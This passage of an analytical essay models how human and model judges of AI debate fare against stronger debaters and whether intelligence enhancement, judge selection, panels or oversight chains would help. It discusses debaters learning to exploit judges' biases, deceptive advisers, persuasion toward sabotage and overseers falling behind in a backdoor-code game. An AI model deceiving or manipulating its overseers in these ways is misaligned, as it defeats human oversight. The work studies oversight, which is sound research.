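Michael and colleagues report that their judges varied in skill. The top two together judged 36 debates between human debaters and got all of them right, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. Some of the variation could be luck. If the top two judged 18 debates each, a judge with the average accuracy of 84% would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record, and there were up to 19 judges. Nobody tested what the best judges did differently.

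Experience in a subject has not proved a useful predictor so far. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people with medical or legal experience did not do significantly better. But their experience was self-reported, which is a crude measure and little evidence of how well they reason.

What judges paid attention to seems more promising. In the detective debates, human judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The 30% who could tell which side was using a trick chose that side less often than other judges (48% compared with 63%). Similarly, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped models that checked the critic's claims. But physical evidence may have pointed to the culprit in the easier stories, so telling judges to focus on it might not help.

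Most of these experiments could not have identified good judges anyway. In both the science and the detective debates, each person judged only one debate, so an individual's score was either 0% or 100%. A short reasoning test beforehand would at least have let the researchers compare high and low scorers as groups. Measuring individuals takes much longer. To reliably tell a judge who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time, researchers would need each to judge about 150 debates. At the 11 minutes per debate that Rahman and colleagues report, that is more than 27 hours of work per person.

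### Whether models can stand in for people

Human judges are expensive, so it matters whether weak models can fairly replace them. The models can look like good substitutes when compared on average accuracy. In the COVID-19 debates, people were right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o 69.8% and Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their real participants to imitate, its accuracy rose to 78.5%, further from the human figure.

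Judges with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes. GPT-4o, without an assigned background, gave the same verdict as the human judge in 68% of debates. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree in 58% of debates if their mistakes were unrelated, and in all of them if their mistakes were identical. Most of GPT-4o's mistakes were therefore in debates that the human judge got right.

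The same model can also look like a good substitute for human judges in one experiment and a bad one in another. Qwen2.5-7B matched people on COVID-19 claims, but in the science debates its accuracy fell by almost 10 points while people's rose by 16. Rahman and colleagues found that the model had little sensitivity to the order of arguments, while Carro and colleagues found a lot.

Human judges also show order effects. In the detective debates, they were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each always had the same speaking order, so the gap may partly be due to some stories being harder than others.

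Models are the best substitutes for human judges when there is an information gap. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates, the model judge and the human judges all depended on the debaters for evidence, and both kinds of judge gained 28 points over direct answering. When nothing is hidden, a model judge brings far more knowledge to the debate than a person does, and Carro and colleagues think this is why their models had so little to gain. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* also warns that a model may be a poor substitute when the judge's prior beliefs matter.

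Results from model judges are therefore good evidence about using models as overseers, but we can't infer from them how steeply human accuracy rises with ability or falls as debaters improve. They are also a poor guide to how people would cope with debaters trained to win. A debater trained against Gemma would mainly need to learn to speak first, which would teach us little about how to deceive a person. The human judges in these experiments faced only other people or models that had not been trained to win debates, so their weaknesses are much less tested.

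## What a judge a few standard deviations better would gain

If ordinary people are not good enough judges for very capable debaters, more intelligent people might be. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on human intelligence amplification (HIA), considers gains of 30 or 50 IQ points (two to just over three standard deviations), enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one.

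### The case for smarter people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for enhancing human intelligence in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people could in principle solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want, but today's researchers can't tell whether a proposed solution works. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they were close to making gold. In ordinary science, failed experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but a failed experiment with a superintelligence might kill everyone. They think people a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and reach the point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed".

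This argument is about the judge's level. Someone whose confidence in an idea has nothing to do with whether it is right is guessing, whoever came up with the idea. But Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to spend years or decades working out how to build an aligned superintelligence, and only after the world has stopped the race to develop AI. They don't expect these people to supervise a superintelligence by listening to its arguments.

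*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) adds a more general argument, known as the reversal test. Making humanity less intelligent would presumably not reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. The essay also predicts that smarter AI researchers would realise that nobody can monitor or control AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities) and would stop trying to build it, in which case the people best able to judge debates might refuse to do so.

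### The case against

The 2023 forum post *We have to Upgrade* argues that people must augment their own minds, probably with brain-computer interfaces, before they lose control of AI. It estimates that augmentation would take about 15 years, but that people have about six years of control left. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, replied that the available enhancements could not "keep up" with AGI for more than a few weeks or months, because AI research would keep improving the AI while brains stayed much the same. Shulman thought enhancement could still help people make better early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI, if many of them had it before AGI arrived.

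A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* also thought enhancement would come too late to control an AI much smarter than people, but gave one of the better arguments for enhancement. The commenter argued that our species is only just intelligent enough to have technology, so another 20 or 30 IQ points might make a real difference to problems as hard as alignment.

Intelligence might also be the wrong thing to improve. Another commenter observed that millions of people have IQs above 145 but almost none of them work on the risks of AI, so strategic competence may have little to do with intelligence. This is weak evidence about judging debates, since choosing a career is a different task from finding the flaw in an argument, but it does suggest that a higher IQ might bring only a small gain in judging skill.

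So advocates and critics partly agree. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Shulman, doubt that smarter people could keep pace with AI that continues to improve. We can use the rating model to estimate how much a better judge would gain and how long the gain would last.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose the judge's general rating rises by d points. If the judge's slope is mG, its domain rating rises by mG × d. Every 400 points in the game multiply the odds of success by ten, so:

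new odds = old odds × 10^(mG × d / 400)

The debaters' rating affects the judge's starting odds but doesn't appear in the multiplier, so the judge's odds improve by the same factor whether the debaters are slightly or vastly better than the judge.

To apply this to people, we need to know how many rating points one standard deviation of human ability is worth. No accepted conversion exists. The table assumes first 100 and then 200 domain points per standard deviation, and these figures are assumptions rather than estimates from data. Three standard deviations are then worth 300 or 600 points, which multiply the odds by about 5.6 or 32:

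| Debaters' lead in domain rating | Original judge | Judge 300 points better | Judge 600 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 85% | 97% |
| 400 | 9% | 36% | 76% |
| 800 | 1% | 5% | 24% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

Neither assumption is obviously too low. In Yang and colleagues' tests of model judges on misleading comparisons, the smallest judge was right 46% of the time and the best 90%. By the same formula, that difference equals about 400 points.

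An improvement of three standard deviations can take a judge who is 400 points behind from usually failing to succeeding three times out of four. At 2,000 points behind, even the more generous assumption leaves the improved judge with almost no chance, because the improvement is worth only a few hundred points.

When guessing between two answers already gives 50% accuracy, a judge 800 points behind improves from 50.5% to 53% or 62%. At 2,000 points behind, the better judge gets only about one more question right in every 6,000, so its accuracy would be indistinguishable from guessing in any experiment of realistic size.

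### How long the advantage lasts

Debaters don't stand still. If they gain r general points a year and their slope is mH, the judge loses mH × r points of ground in the game every year. The improvement therefore buys this much time before the judge's chances are back where they started:

years bought = (mG × d) / (mH × r)

| Debaters' yearly gain in domain rating | Time bought by 300 points | Time bought by 600 points |
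|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 3 years | 6 years |
| 300 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3,600 | 1 month | 2 months |

The bottom row matches Shulman's "weeks or months", but it requires debaters to improve extraordinarily fast, by 3,600 points a year, which multiplies their odds of winning by a billion. But Shulman was writing about the enhancements available at the time, which probably gave much less than three standard deviations. If they were worth only 50 points, debaters gaining 600 points a year would cancel them in a month.

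The formula measures time from when the better judge starts work, which could be many years away. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* points out that a person enhanced before birth today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Such a judge would do as well in 20 years as an ordinary judge does now only if the debaters gained no more than 15 points a year under the first assumption, or 30 under the second. If they gained 100 points a year, they would be 2,000 points stronger by the time the judge was ready.

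Advocates have two answers to this. One is that AGI may be further away than most people in the field expect. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes a substantial chance that it will take many decades. The other is to stop AI development first, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. That sets r to zero in the formula, so the advantage never shrinks. Their plan therefore depends on the halt at least as much as on the smarter people.

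### When judge level decides

All of this assumes that the debater slope is well above zero. If it were zero, debaters who were 2,000 general points ahead of the judge could still be no better than the judge at the game. In that case, a judge three standard deviations better would succeed 85% or 97% of the time, up from 50%. Under the earlier assumption, the same improvement raises the success rate to 1 in 3,000 at best. The advantage would also last, because further progress in AI would not make the debates harder to judge.

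The multiplier is the same in both cases, but a better judge gains much more here because the starting odds are reasonable. The debater slope is therefore the most important number for somebody deciding whether to invest in better judges.

### When a better judge gains nothing

A judge on the upper plateau already plays the game as well as anyone can, so its slope is zero and the multiplier is 1. Something like this may explain why Elasky and colleagues' stronger judge scored barely higher on the same programming debates. If human judges were in the same position, money would do more good spent on better critics than on making the judges smarter.

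A judge far down on the lower plateau may gain nothing either. If debates about some branch of physics make sense only to people five standard deviations above the average, an improvement of three would leave an average judge just as lost as before.

### When a small rise matters greatly

A judge just below a threshold would gain the most. The rating curve has no sudden jumps, so a threshold must be a very steep stretch. If the slope there were 10, a judge who improved by 60 general points would gain 600 in the game, as much as three standard deviations would bring under the more generous assumption.

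*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposes a threshold for debate and gives a reason to expect one. Debaters in training learn whatever wins. They learn to be honest if the judge notices when an honest debater exposes a lie, and their debates then correct the judge's biases. But if the judge accepts false claims that fit those biases, the debaters learn to exploit them, and the debates make the judge worse. Training with a slightly better judge could therefore produce quite different debaters. The rating model leaves out this effect because it treats the debaters' skill as independent of who is judging.

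Irving and Askell describe the threshold as an intuition, and add that the range between failure and success could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If most people are already above the threshold, enhancement is unnecessary. If it is far above human level, a few standard deviations won't be enough. The case for enhancement is strongest if people are just below the threshold, though it would be a coincidence if human ability happened to fall there.

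*Universality and security amplification* discusses groups of overseers who each see only a small piece of a problem. If their reasoning is "universal", a large enough group can become arbitrarily smart. Otherwise the group gets stuck however many people join, and this is where a smarter overseer would help most.

### Finding better judges instead of making them

If ability follows the usual bell curve, about one person in 740 is already at least three standard deviations above the average. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests looking for "superjudges", by analogy with the superforecasters in Philip Tetlock's research, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals for years. Their skill came partly from methods that other people could learn, and brief training in probability still improved forecasts a year or two later. If judging works the same way, selecting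 and training judges might gain some of the 300 or 600 points without any biological intervention.

Another possibility is to use a group of judges. If a judge is right 60% of the time, a gain of 300 points would raise this to 89%. A majority vote among 37 judges who are each right 60% of the time would do about as well, if their mistakes were independent.

A panel of judges is a good substitute for a better judge when mistakes are random, but probably a poor one when a skilful liar causes them. *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a clever argument that persuades someone to sabotage a project. Showing it to ten copies of that person produces ten saboteurs. Real people differ more than copies do, but a debater trained against human judges would look for arguments that work on most of them. If those arguments leave each judge right less than half the time, voting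 makes the result worse.

### A better first overseer in a chain

A smarter person could also be the first overseer in a chain. In the earlier example with a general gap of 500 and a domain gap of 300, the best chain succeeded 18% of the time. If the first overseer is 100 points better, both gaps shrink by 100. The best chain still has two steps, but each step now succeeds 50% of the time instead of 43%, so the whole chain succeeds 25% of the time.

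The 100 points multiply the odds by 1.5 here, compared with 1.8 in a single game. The gain is smaller because the improvement is divided between the chain's two steps, so each becomes only 50 points easier.

The loss is greater in longer chains. Suppose the general gap is 2,000 points and the game still gives overseers a 200-point head start:

| First overseer | Best number of steps | Chance that the chain succeeds |
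|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0.11% |
| 300 points better | 7 | 0.31% |
| 600 points better | 5 | 0.87% |

The chain helps a great deal here, since a single step by the original overseer would succeed only once in about 32,000 attempts. But the 600 points that would multiply the odds of success by 32 in a single game multiply them by less than 8 in the chain. This is because the models further up the chain cover most of the capability gap, and a smarter person at the bottom doesn't improve those models.

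If the debater slope is zero, the first judge settles the matter alone and the full multiplier applies.

### What the experiments favour

The debate experiments mostly support the case in which the judge's level decides the outcome, because Engels and colleagues found that ratings rose for judges but stayed roughly flat for debaters. This suggests that a better judge would help even against much stronger debaters.

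Relying on this result for debaters far above human level would be rash, since wide gaps between judge and debaters were rare and the two debaters were always equally strong. When only the liar is stronger, or when a model trains against a fixed judge, it again matters how much time a better judge would gain. Other kinds of oversight also look less promising. In the Backdoor Code game, the overseers' performance barely changed with capability while their opponents' rose steeply, so a smarter overseer would gain only a small advantage and soon lose it.

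We don't know this slope for people. Researchers could measure it without enhancing anybody, by testing people's reasoning and then having them judge the same debates. If average judges are right 60% of the time and judges three standard deviations above average are 300 points better, about 30 verdicts from each group, each by a different person, would usually be enough to show the difference. If the gap is only 50 points, it would take about 800 verdicts from each group. The smaller experiment would still test the more optimistic assumptions in this section.

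Researchers would also have to vary the debaters' skill, to see whether good judges still outperform weaker ones as the arguments improve. They would need to test judges on several subjects because, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out, skill at judging one subject may not carry over to another. If it doesn't, success on questions with known answers is weak evidence that judges will succeed on the questions for which people need oversight.

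Testing people against debaters far above human level is harder, because somebody has to know the right answers. Chess may get around this problem. In *Deception Chess*, a forum project, a person plays against a computer with the help of three advisers, one honest and two deceptive, without knowing which is which. The advisers in the first game were people, but chess programs, which play far better than any human, could replace them and also check the advice afterwards.

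Chess players have Elo ratings, so an experimenter could vary the player's level and the advisers' strength separately, without guessing how much skill a standard deviation represents. Stronger players would win more often even without advice, so each would also have to play alone as a baseline. The experiment would measure how much a human judge's success with superhuman advisers changes with the judge's own skill, though only for one narrow skill.
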